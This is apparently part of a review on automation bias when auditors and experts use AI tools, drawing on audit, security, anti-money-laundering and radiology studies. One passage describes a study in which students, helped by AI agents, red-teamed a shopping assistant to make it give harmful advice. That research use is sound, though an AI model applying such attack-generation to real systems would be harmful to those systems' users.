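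Bonner and Majors conclude that the instruction fully removed the harm from pre-filling, which is a little stronger than their data support. The gap between the two forms shrank from 2.43 correct ratings to 0.85. The remaining gap could be due to chance, but so could the shrinkage, since its p-value was 0.063 even on the more lenient one-tailed test, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The groups had only 27 or 28 people each. The score for changed risks also counted only the direction of the change, which the instruction told auditors to concentrate on, so it cannot show whether they chose the right number.

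An audit firm could easily adapt the idea, for example by asking whether anything since the last assessment should raise or lower each rating. This would suit ratings carried over from an earlier audit. It would help less with a tool's first draft about a new system, where the auditor has no earlier state for comparison. Bonner and Majors tested only junior staff on a single task, and they suggest that senior auditors may have a stronger habit of repeating last year's work.

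### Drafted findings in an AI audit

The closest test on people auditing AI is an experiment by Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* Seventy-one students on a US university course tried to make an AI shopping assistant fail, for instance by getting it to recommend a supplement in place of medication. Most had never done such testing. Each student worked for 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with three AI agents, and about half started with the agents.

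The agents handled most of the work. A scenario generator proposed messages to send to the assistant. When a conversation ended, a detector identified any failures and gave each a category and severity. A report generator then drafted the finding. The student could edit the draft, including its verdict, category and severity, before submitting it.

With the agents, the average share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Thirty students had a higher success rate with help, six had a lower one, and the other 35 had no success either way. Students also used more strategies, 3.3 on average, up from 2.5. As a group they had already used every strategy without help, so the agents mainly led more students to try the rarer ones.

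The scenario generator also influenced the attacks that students wrote themselves. Six students described a narrowing effect, and one reported copying the style of the AI prompts after using a few. But students' own attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time when the agents were available and 4.4% when they were not. Some students said the suggestions had taught them what to try. The detector may also have made them more inclined to call an attack successful.

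That second possibility also affects the main result, because the students judged their own success. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the increase from 4.0% to 14.2% may partly reflect a change in how students interpreted the assistant's replies. They suggest that experts judge the conversations again without knowing which ones had AI help. Until then, the increase is good evidence that the agents changed what students reported, but weaker evidence that the students found more real failures.

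Once the agents had produced an assessment, students seldom altered it:

- The detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 exchanges in the assisted condition. The student's category matched the detector's in 264 of the 275 (96%).
- The student's severity rating matched the detector's in 222 of the 275 (81%).
- Students submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports (94%) without changing a word.
- Students rated 43% of exchanges "high" or "critical" with the agents and 14% without them.

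One student admitted that with AI help "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". The time limit must have contributed. The assisted students averaged more than four exchanges in 12 minutes, which left less than three minutes per exchange to attack, read the reply and deal with the report. A student who wanted to find as many failures as possible also had little reason to polish a draft.

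High agreement alone does not establish automation bias, because the detector may often have been right. Some agreement would also arise even if the detector had no influence, since the student, the scenario generator and the detector all worked from the same eight categories, and the student had usually picked one as the target before the attack. Park and colleagues could learn more by running the detector on the 248 unassisted exchanges and checking how often it matches the judgments students made without it. A stronger test would give students some deliberately wrong assessments, as Skitka's flight simulator did.

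The figures also suggest that students exercised some independent judgement. The detector flagged 275 exchanges, but students recorded only 51 successful attacks, so they did not count at least 224 of the flagged exchanges as successes. Several complained that the detector reported too much. They seem to have kept its labels while often rejecting its implied conclusion, or to have treated many flagged failures as too minor or irrelevant. Either way, agreement on a category is a poor substitute for a record of the final verdict. At least 82 exchanges were rated "high" or "critical" but not counted as successful attacks, so the severity ratings alone could easily mislead a reader.

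The detector and the shopping assistant both ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, so they may well have shared blind spots, which also makes the detector weaker as a second opinion. If both models accepted the same false health claim, the detector would not warn the student. The experiment has no data on such omissions, because nobody independently established which replies were failures.

### What the readers of the reports needed

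Park and colleagues then showed the students' records to four people who evaluate AI systems in e-commerce. A dashboard showed them how many exchanges had tested each attack strategy, type of failure and product category, and let them open the underlying conversations. Where a student and the detector disagreed, the dashboard showed both judgments.

The audit's readers needed more than a list of failures to act on. They wanted to know what the audit had covered, including the attempts that found no failure, since ten failures in twelve tries mean something different from ten in a thousand. One asked who had taken part and what the broad label "safety" included. Another wanted to check a repair by repeating the successful attack under the same conditions. They disagreed about what to look at first. One began with the most frequent failures and another with the most severe, while a third put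 privacy, fairness and policy problems ahead of both, however rare. A summary that a tool has already ranked by one of these criteria would suit only some of them.

The practitioners were as interested in the agents as in the shopping assistant. They asked when the attack strategies had last been updated and why the generator had proposed a particular message. They also worried that the generator's suggestions would become too alike. One said of the change in the work, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents."

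Park and colleagues conclude that an audit record should show which parts an agent wrote, what the auditor accepted or changed, and which versions of the agents and the target system were in use. The unedited drafts show the need for this, because a reader of 150 fluent reports under students' names cannot otherwise tell which sentences a student had considered. The record would not prove that anyone had thought about an unchanged sentence, but it would identify the sentences that nobody rewrote. Four interviews in one industry are a small basis for general rules, but recording this information would make sense in almost any audit.

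### Delve and the conclusions in the draft

*Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), an anonymous post published in March, accuses the compliance start-up Delve of an extreme version of this process, in which the draft contains the auditor's conclusion before there is anything to audit. The post's author, who claims to work for one of Delve's clients, analyses hundreds of SOC 2 reports from a leaked spreadsheet. Delve's chief executive described the leaked documents to clients as draft audit reports.

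The post's author searched 494 reports for a single sentence about security software and found it in 493. This result is often repeated as 493 near-identical reports, which overstates it, because sharing a sentence does not make reports near-identical. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* reasonably argues that companies adopting the same standard controls will describe them in much the same words.

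Other findings in the post are harder to explain this way. It says that some drafts contained test procedures, test results and a final verdict before the client had supplied a company description, a diagram or a signature. Of the reports, 259 were Type II, in which an auditor tests whether controls worked over a period of time. According to deepdelver, all 259 stated that the auditor could not test a control on staffing changes because the client had made no significant changes. They all gave similar reasons for not testing the controls on security incidents and on deleting departing customers' data, and the sentence on incidents was missing the same word each time.

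Standard controls can explain why the drafts have identical descriptions of what an auditor should test, but they are unlikely to explain identical facts about 259 companies. If each company independently had only a 5% chance of a significant staffing change during the period, the chance that none had one would be about two in a million. If the post's counts are right, the results in these drafts were almost certainly template text.

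What happened next is disputed. Delve says that its templates come from auditors, and that customers receive a draft report to edit before licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final one. This order would be harmless if the auditors replaced every placeholder with their own result. To find out whether they did, an investigator would have to compare the drafts with the final reports and with the auditors' records of what they tested.

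The case mixes three faults that call for different remedies:

- **Fabricated evidence.** The post alleges that Delve supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place and marked security training as complete for employees who had done none. Delve says that customers were responsible for correcting its templates. If the allegation is true, this is fraud, and it could deceive even an auditor who read every page.
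- **Signing without examining.** The post accuses audit firms of rubber-stamping reports. An auditor who does this knowingly has made no judgment for a tool to bias.
- **Automation bias.** An honest auditor opens the evidence, sees "no exceptions noted" already in the results field, and looks less hard for an exception than a blank field would have required.

Only the last of these faults resembles the experiments, and the allegations are mainly about the other two. The Delve affair is therefore weak evidence about how often automation bias occurs in audits. But all three faults can produce the same document, with a clean conclusion and a valid signature. An auditor who always signs the draft unchanged, whether from dishonesty or misplaced trust, catches nothing the tool missed.

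Delve continued to deny the allegations. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, quoted Delve's chief executive as saying that the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context. In early April the company said that it had found evidence of a breach by someone posing as a customer, and it parted ways with its backer, the start-up investor Y Combinator. According to a timeline republished by Infinity Compliance, the chief executive also apologised, acknowledged operational gaps during rapid growth, and offered all customers free repeat audits with a new network of auditors. The apology did not include an admission of fabrication.

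The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which publishes the standards for SOC 2 examinations, is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor that it does not name. In a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page, the AICPA says it will act against members who broke professional standards and help state authorities deal with unlicensed practitioners. The notice contains no findings. The threatened sanctions target the accountants who sign, since the institute has no comparable power over a software company.

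### Auditors' independence from tool providers

The audit profession was concerned about these tools before the Delve affair. Linford & Company, an audit firm, describes AICPA guidance from June 2021 that covered auditors' business relationships with tool providers. In February 2026, a month before the post about Delve, an auditor told the Journal of Accountancy that one could compare any five reports from some high-volume providers and "they're all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it".

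More detailed guidance followed in April, in the AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) and an accompanying article in the Journal of Accountancy. They address a common arrangement in which a company buys a compliance tool and the tool's provider introduces it to an auditor. The auditor's formal client is the company, but the provider may be the source of the auditor's next hundred clients. The article identifies two main threats: undue influence, meaning pressure to give up one's own judgment, and self-interest, meaning a financial reason to please the provider. It gives examples of terms that should worry an auditor:

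- The auditor depends on one provider for a large share of its referrals, or works with that provider exclusively.
- The provider sells the tool and the examination as a package and sets the auditor's fee, or can change it at will.
- The provider imposes a deadline without regard to how much evidence the auditor needs.
- The provider may observe the audit work or sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client.
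- The auditor has to pay the provider for access to evidence.
- A promise not to disparage the provider prevents the auditor from telling the client about problems.

An auditor with such an arrangement has to judge how serious the threat to its independence is and apply safeguards. If no safeguard is sufficient, the auditor must decline or stop the examination. If the provider is itself a "responsible party" for what the auditor examines, the auditor must be independent of the provider as well as the client. Whether the provider is a responsible party depends on its services and the scope of the examination. KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, advises companies choosing an auditor to check that it is also independent of the tool provider.

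In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026), an AICPA vice president supports software that organises a client's information or makes an examination more efficient, and says most firms use it properly. She objects to vendors that allegedly promise clean opinions and draft boilerplate reports for accountants who took no part in the work.

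These rules protect auditors from commercial pressure, which is only part of the problem. The staff auditors in Bonner and Majors' experiment had nothing to gain from last year's ratings, and Park's students had no contract with the maker of the detector. Both groups still tended to keep what they were given. A firm could follow every rule on referrals and fees, and its auditors could still tend to keep pre-filled results. Commercial pressure would probably strengthen this tendency, because a fixed fee and a short deadline discourage auditors from spending time on changes to the draft.

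The AICPA's changes to peer review, in which accountants inspect other firms' work, address the auditor's judgment more directly. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that reviewing a single examination is often not enough. A reviewer who sees warning signs, such as unreasonably short timelines, may select about five examinations led by different partners and compare them. If the reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm's work does not respond to each client's own risks, the examinations do not meet professional standards. The firm may then have to revise its quality procedures or pay for an outside review of completed work.

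Comparing reports from different examinations is a good way to find template conclusions, because each report can look sensible by itself. It will work less well when a tool uses a language model to write a different draft for each client. An auditor could then accept every draft without producing two reports with the same wording, although matching sample sizes and tests might still reveal the tool's use.

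## Severity scores and ranked queues

Compliance tools often give each finding a severity score, a number or grade for how serious it is, and sort the findings by it. The score can pull the auditor's own rating towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Even if the auditor is immune to anchoring, the score can determine which findings they read, because the tool may hide those below a threshold or the auditor may start at the top of the list and run out of time.

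### Anchors and thresholds

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured anchoring among 28 pathology staff, just over half of them with more than 15 years' experience. Each person estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images and, two weeks later, repeated the task with an AI estimate on the screen. The researchers treated the final answer as a weighted average:

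F = (1 − w)I + wA

Here I is the person's initial estimate, A is the AI's estimate and w is the weight the person gives to the AI's estimate. The value of w is 0 for a person who ignores the AI and 1 for a person who copies it. When the researchers estimated the two weights separately, they got 0.55 for the person's own estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. A ten-second limit per image raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48.

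Giving the AI nearly half the weight can be reasonable, because the average of two decent estimates is often better than either. With no time limit, the AI cut the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. A wrong AI estimate is most dangerous near a cut-off. For example, one kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist correctly estimates 20% and the AI wrongly suggests 35%, then with w = 0.44 the final answer is 26.6%, and an inadequate sample goes to the laboratory.

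In 38 of the 560 aided assessments (7%), participants whose unaided estimates were on the correct side of the 25% threshold moved to the wrong side when the AI's estimate was wrong. In another 29, participants moved from the wrong side to the correct side when the AI's estimate was correct. Some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency, which the study could not measure because nobody rated the images twice without AI.

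The best place for a threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply a standard formula to security alerts. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, C_FN the cost of closing a real one and C_FP the cost of investigating a harmless one. Investigating is worthwhile when p × C_FN is at least (1 − p) × C_FP, which gives the threshold

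t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a wasted investigation, the cut-off t is 1/11, or about 9%. A tool that uses the common cut-off of 50% treats the two errors as equally bad. Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their approach on recorded network traffic with fixed rules in place of analysts, so they did not measure how people respond to a score. The formula also works only if the score is an accurate probability. Most severity scores are not probabilities, and a 7 out of 10 does not mean a 70% chance of an attack.

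### How a software vulnerability gets its score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a widely used severity score for software flaws, from 0 to 10. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, studied version 3.1, in which a rater makes eight choices:

- how the attacker reaches the flaw (over a network, from a neighbouring network, locally or by physical access)
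- whether the attack is complex
- what access rights the attacker needs beforehand
- whether another person has to do something, such as open a file
- whether the damage extends beyond the security boundary of the flawed component, which CVSS calls "scope"
- how badly the attack affects confidentiality, integrity and availability (three separate ratings)

Each choice corresponds to a number in a formula. Take a browser flaw that lets a malicious web page take over the browser of anyone who opens it. The attack comes over a network (0.85), is simple (0.77), needs no access rights (0.85) and requires the victim to open the page (0.62). All three effects are high (0.56 each). If the damage stays within the browser, the calculation is:

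exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) ≈ 5.87

The sum is 8.71, which CVSS rounds up to 8.8, a "high" severity. If the rater decides the damage extends beyond the browser, slightly different constants apply and the score is 9.6, which is "critical". A company that repairs critical flaws first would treat the same flaw differently because of one yes-or-no answer.

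NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation* found that scores from the formula differ from the recorded opinions of CVSS's own experts by only 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. When two people score the same flaw very differently, the difference therefore comes from their answers to the eight questions. The close match does not show that the experts were right about the damage a flaw will do. Critics cited by Wunder and colleagues say the formula has no empirical or theoretical justification.

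### Raters who disagree with each other and with themselves

Wunder and colleagues asked 196 people who used CVSS at work to score four vulnerabilities each. Participants had an average of 6.5 years' experience with CVSS. The researchers picked common types of flaw and the scoring choices that experts had described as troublesome, so the results probably overstate disagreement on CVSS as a whole.

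Raters did worst on scope. For each of five vulnerabilities, about 60% said the scope was unchanged and 40% said it had changed. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." According to the official documentation, the scope had changed for two of the five, so the majority was wrong on those two.

Raters also disagreed about whether visiting a website counts as user interaction when malicious code stored on the site runs at every visit. According to the documentation, it does, but only 58% of raters scored it that way. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy. People who consulted the documentation while scoring scored more accurately, but about 30% of all participants had never read it.

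Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them gave at least one a different severity grade. In total, 51 of the 118 grades changed (43%). No AI tool was involved, and the raters received no new information. An experimenter who showed people an AI score between two such ratings could easily mistake this inconsistency for anchoring.

A shared score would make ratings more consistent, which is useful when people are this unreliable. But if ten analysts copy the same score, they have not judged the severity independently, so their agreement is not evidence that the score is right. A score can also hide the fact that someone decided on the result first and chose the inputs to match. One participant admitted arbitrarily choosing "physical" access to get a low score, because the honest answers would have produced one that seemed too high.

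FIRST published the specification for version 4.0 of the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) after this study. According to the security company Sophos, the new version distinguishes passive from active user interaction and rates effects on the flawed system separately from effects on other systems. These changes address two of the disputed choices, but we cannot tell from Wunder and colleagues' data whether raters now agree more.

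The usual published score also leaves out local circumstances. NIST's National Vulnerability Database supplies only the base ratings, which are the same for every organisation. A flaw therefore has the same base score on an isolated test machine as on a payroll server, and someone at the company has to adjust for the difference. Only 55% of Wunder and colleagues' participants used the optional scores that account for such differences.

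### Security analysts with an AI verdict

Bono (2025) tested both anchoring and filtering in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Bono works at Microsoft, which makes the AI agent in the trial. The agent classifies emails that employees have reported as possible phishing (attempts to trick them into revealing passwords or opening harmful files).

Each of 167 security analysts sorted 25 emails. One group saw an AI agent's verdict and explanation for each email, with the emails it had labelled malicious listed first. A control group saw the emails in random order and had no AI. Another group saw them in the agent's order but without verdicts, and did not know that an AI had sorted the queue. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created some by changing verdicts and attaching plausible explanations. Every queue contained one email wrongly labelled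 malicious and one wrongly labelled harmless.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts correct with the verdict | Control group correct |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | 88% | 82% |
| Not malicious, correctly | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, wrongly | 46% | 52% |
| Not malicious, wrongly | 54% | 83% |

These percentages work out to about 21 correct decisions per queue with the agent and 17 without it. The improvement came mostly from harmless emails, which the control group often mistook for attacks. But the share of tool misses that participants caught fell from 83% to 54%. Skitka found the same combination in the flight simulator, where the participants were students rather than professionals and received a prompt rather than a written explanation.

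Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts, partly because they spent more time on malicious emails than the control group did. The evidence is fairly weak. Each analyst saw only one email wrongly labelled malicious, and with just over 50 people in each group, the data are still compatible with a 25-percentage-point increase in errors. The effect of a wrong "not malicious" verdict is much clearer, though some of it may come from the order of the queue, and Bono does not report how the group with the sorted queue but no verdicts did on these emails.

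In the actual product, the agent automatically closes emails it labels harmless, so analysts never see them. This filter accounts for roughly four-fifths of the productivity gain. With it, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, assuming the agent made no mistakes. In a less favourable scenario, where a fifth of the emails were malicious and the agent made some mistakes, they found 3.1 times as many.

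Bono defends the filter by arguing that analysts would mostly agree with the agent's harmless verdicts, so showing them those emails has little benefit. But analysts disagreed with more than half of the harmless verdicts that were wrong. Suppose the agent flags 80% of malicious emails. Analysts who see only the flagged emails and confirm 88% of the malicious ones find 70% of all malicious emails (0.8 × 0.88). If they also read the rest and catch 54% of the agent's misses, they find 81%. The true benefit may be smaller, because Bono made the "missed" emails from ones that the agent had recognised, and emails that the agent actually misses could be harder for people too.

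The threshold formula helps decide whether the extra detection is worth the time. Bono told analysts that 5% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were wrong, and paid them on a scale that gave four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. That four-to-one ratio gives a threshold of 20%, above the 5% error rate, so closing these emails unread would be sensible. If a missed attack is a hundred times as bad as a wasted check, the threshold falls to about 1% and somebody should read the emails.

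*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) compared the draft verdicts of a similar tool, an AI companion in daily use at a security operations centre, with the analysts' decisions. The two matched on 72 tickets and conflicted on seven, all of which the companion had drafted as "malicious" and the analyst closed as harmless. Six of the conflicts were judgment calls. In the seventh, the alert contained a link to a known malware sample as background reading, and the companion wrote as though it had found that sample on the computer.

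The paper takes the correction as a sign that the analysts stayed vigilant, which is reasonable for drafts that raised an alarm. No analyst overturned a "harmless" draft. Those drafts may all have been correct, but the number of matching verdicts cannot establish that.

### Scored alerts about money laundering

Banks must check enormous numbers of payments for money laundering. DataRobot's *Reduce False Positives for Anti Money Laundering (AML)*, a software vendor's guide, describes the usual process. Fixed rules scan customers' transactions for warning signs, each match produces an alert, and an investigator reviews it. Many banks find that most alerts are false alarms, so vendors offer a machine-learning model that scores the alerts. In DataRobot's version, alerts above a set threshold go to investigators, and the bank can close those below it automatically, give them a shorter review or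 leave them at the end of the queue.

Payments therefore pass through two filters before a person sees them. A payment that matches no rule is never scored, even if it might have scored as highly suspicious. If a payment matches a rule but scores low, an investigator may never see it.

The score is also only an indirect measure of laundering. DataRobot's model predicts whether a case will lead to a suspicious activity report, which a bank files with the authorities. *Developing a scoring model for managing money laundering transactions using machine learning* (Halford, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) likewise uses historical data to predict whether an alert is a true or false positive. If investigators have habitually dismissed a certain kind of laundering, a model trained on their decisions will tend to give it a low score. Once the bank closes low-scoring alerts unread, investigators make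 no new decisions about them that could correct the model.

Halford and colleagues tried their model in a working environment to see whether it could reduce analysts' workload. Whether a score of 90 makes an investigator see guilt in an ordinary payment is a separate question, and experiments or supervisors' findings that isolate the score's effect on investigators are hard to find. A bank could test this cheaply by giving investigators the same alert with a high score, a low score or no score.

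To check the threshold, somebody has to read a random sample of the alerts below it. If investigators read 300 low-scoring alerts and find nothing suspicious, the true share of suspicious ones could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. Among 50,000 closed alerts, that would be about 500 cases.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Medicine has better experiments, because researchers can often establish later whether a patient had the disease. The best known, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image, the radiologists saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately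 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced readers still gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares readers' results with good and bad suggestions but doesn't show how they did without a tool, so part of the gap may come from good suggestions raising accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the figures do not transfer directly to practice, because the system was simulated and its error rate of 12 in 40 is high.

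In newer studies, inexperienced readers are consistently vulnerable, but the results for experts conflict. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written cases that included an AI's estimate of cancer risk as a percentage. Each case had one version with a sensible estimate and another with an estimate that was wrong by at least 33 percentage points, and different trainees saw each version. Junior trainees made correct decisions about what to do next 77% of the time with sensible estimates and 45% of the time with wrong ones. The rate for senior trainees barely changed, at 91% and 89%.

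This design isolates the effect of a score better than Dratsch's does, because the cases differed only in the AI's output. That output also included a sentence interpreting the number, so the number alone may have a smaller effect. The cases were synthetic, and there were only ten trainees at each level.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, studied the real mistakes of a commercial AI product. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans, with and without the AI. Inexperienced readers were certain that 63% of the spots the AI wrongly marked were normal when they read the scans without it, but only 23% when they saw its marks. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60% to 47%, which could be chance, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each group had only three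 people. The AI also helped the inexperienced readers find all the real aneurysms, compared with 69% without it.

Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. A reader can therefore act on a high score without believing it, and training people to be more sceptical would not change that.

Among experienced breast-screening readers, false alarms sometimes had the opposite effect. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten of them read 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with an AI that marked any area scoring at least 10 out of 100. On healthy women whom the AI wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. (On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their performance fell sharply.)

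A case in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report on the full study, suggests a reason. The AI put three marks on a normal mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured them, which would still be anchoring, but downwards. The study did not test this explanation, and practice could also have contributed, since every reader saw the cases without AI first.

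Lowering the threshold to avoid missed cancers would also add marks, and in the same study readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on those with none. Readers may dismiss false alarms, so the researchers advise vendors to minimise missed cancers, but without increasing the number of marks.

Radiologists may also be more suspicious of an AI than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists reviewed a first reading by either an AI or another radiologist. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that reading came from the AI, mainly because the radiologists removed more of its false alarms. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 81% against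 85%, because it made more errors. The radiologists saw boxes around suspicious areas but no scores, so the study is better evidence about attitudes to AI than about anchoring on a number.

Scores can also affect confidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees sometimes kept their category after seeing the AI's output but changed how confident they were, mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. An auditor could likewise become surer of a rating without looking at more evidence.

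Radiologists can still benefit from AI. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that AI support made them more accurate at detecting breast cancer. They looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, which is efficient as long as the AI marks the right areas.

### Severity scores for AI audit findings

Comparable experiments on severity scores in AI audits are hard to find. The students in Park's experiment kept most of the detector's severity ratings, but none of those ratings were deliberately wrong. The case for concern therefore rests mainly on evidence from security and medicine. A biopsy or a later scan can show a radiologist that a rating was wrong, but an AI auditor who rates a fault in a hiring system as minor will rarely hear about the applicants harmed, who may not know that the system rejected them.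 If experienced radiologists resist wrong suggestions partly because they have learned from such feedback, experience may protect auditors less.

The missing model versions in the logging example would be particularly hard to score. The gap harms nobody directly, but it prevents anyone from finding out why the system rejected an applicant. Wunder and colleagues studied two weaknesses of this kind, which cause no damage alone but make an attack easier. The CVSS specification gives a severity of "none" to anything that does no damage, yet only 9% of raters gave that grade to one weakness and 7% to the other. An audit tool that scored each finding by its direct harm would put the missing versions near the bottom of the list, below faults that an investigator could detect only with complete logs.

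Auditors also lack the figures they need to set a threshold properly, because nobody can say with much confidence how bad it is to miss a fault in a hiring system. But they can use the formula in reverse to work out what a given threshold implies. If a tool hides possible faults that have less than a 30% chance of being real, that threshold is right only if a missed fault is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as an unnecessary check. Few auditors would accept that ratio if a vendor stated it directly.

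Low scores probably deserve more suspicion than high ones. An auditor who lowers a high score has to justify the change, and may worry about blame if the tool proves right. The same auditor can accept a low score without explanation and save time. The phishing trial fits this pattern, since the analysts' clearest errors came from accepting wrong "not malicious" verdicts.

An auditor who rates a finding before seeing the tool's score would avoid anchoring on that score, but this works only for findings that reach the auditor. It also helps if the tool shows the ratings behind the score, because an auditor can check a claim that a fault affects 200 applicants, or that a recruiter reviews every rejection, but not a bare 4 out of 10. One of Wunder and colleagues' participants said, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring."

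## Dashboards and problems the tool did not flag

When a tool gives a severity score, the auditor at least knows there is a finding to assess. Most requirements on a compliance dashboard show only a green status, with no finding. An auditor makes an omission error when they take green to mean there is no problem and so miss one that exists.

### What a green status can mean

Requirements can be green on a dashboard for different reasons, but the auditor sees the same colour each time. In the logging example, the requirement is green because the logs passed a test for 180 days of storage, but the tool never checked whether the entries include the model version. Another requirement might be green because the tool has no test for it and the vendor made green the default. A third might be green because the tool lost its connection to a server in March and still displays the last result.

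A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that a requirement is unmet before anyone tests it and *s*, as before, the share of problems that the tool flags. If the tool raises no false alarms, the chance of a problem behind a green status is

*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

With *p* = 10% and *s* = 80%, that chance is about 2%. If the tool tested nothing, *s* is zero and the chance is still 10%. A green status in the second case is more than four times as likely to hide a problem, but the auditor cannot tell the two cases apart.

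*s* also depends on the kind of problem. The storage test would catch almost every log that the company deletes too early but no missing model versions, so a single accuracy figure for the tool would not help an auditor much.

### Cancers the software left unmarked

Breast screening provides the best evidence on how experts respond when software flags nothing. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a reader then decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports a follow-up to a British trial of one such product. The researchers gave 20 of the trial's readers 60 new cases, 30 of them cancers, and deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. The readers did so badly that the researchers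 then showed the same cases to 19 other readers without the software.

| What the software did with the cancer | Correct decisions with the software | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas (11 cancers) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cancers) | 21% | 46% |

Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the images. Without them, the figures for cancers with no marks were 33% and 54%.

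The two groups were made up of different readers, who were not randomly assigned. The readers without the software did better even on the cancers it had marked correctly, where it should have helped, and they wrongly recalled slightly more healthy women. They may have been more willing to recall anyone. But the difference between the groups was 9 percentage points for correctly marked cancers and 25 for cancers with no marks, so that willingness is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

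Readers had some reason to trust an unmarked image. In the earlier trial, each set of cases had only one or two cancers among its 7 to 13 unmarked cases. The new set had nine among 27. Some readers seem not to have noticed the change. Only ten returned the questionnaire afterwards, but four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, when that proportion had roughly doubled. Five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer of them were distracting. If a test in a compliance tool breaks and stops raising alarms, auditors could similarly think it has improved.

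Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may have searched unmarked images less carefully, or they may have seen something doubtful and let the lack of a mark reassure them. In an audit, the first mistake would be not opening the logs. The second would be opening them, seeing that no column gives the model version, and assuming that the tool would have flagged this if it mattered. Requiring auditors to open every file would help only with the first.

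### Stronger and weaker readers

The original trial had found no significant effect of the software on average. Its 50 readers had judged 180 cases both with and without the software, so Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, could look for effects that the average might hide. They used the judgements made without the software to rate each cancer's difficulty, as the share of readers who missed it, and each reader's ability, as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled. A reader who recalled 80% of the cancers and 20% of the healthy women would score 0.6.

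The software raised the 44 weaker readers' detection rate for the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the six strongest readers' rate for the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points. The strongest readers had found 40% of the difficult cancers unaided. With the software they found about 26%, slightly less than the weaker readers had found without it.

This result needs caution because the researchers chose the cut-offs for "strong" and "difficult" after looking at the data, and six readers is a very small sample. People selected for a high score also tend to score lower the next time, with or without software. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this explains the fall, because readers' ability was not significantly correlated with the share of cancers they found. But the p-value was 0.08, which does not rule out a correlation.

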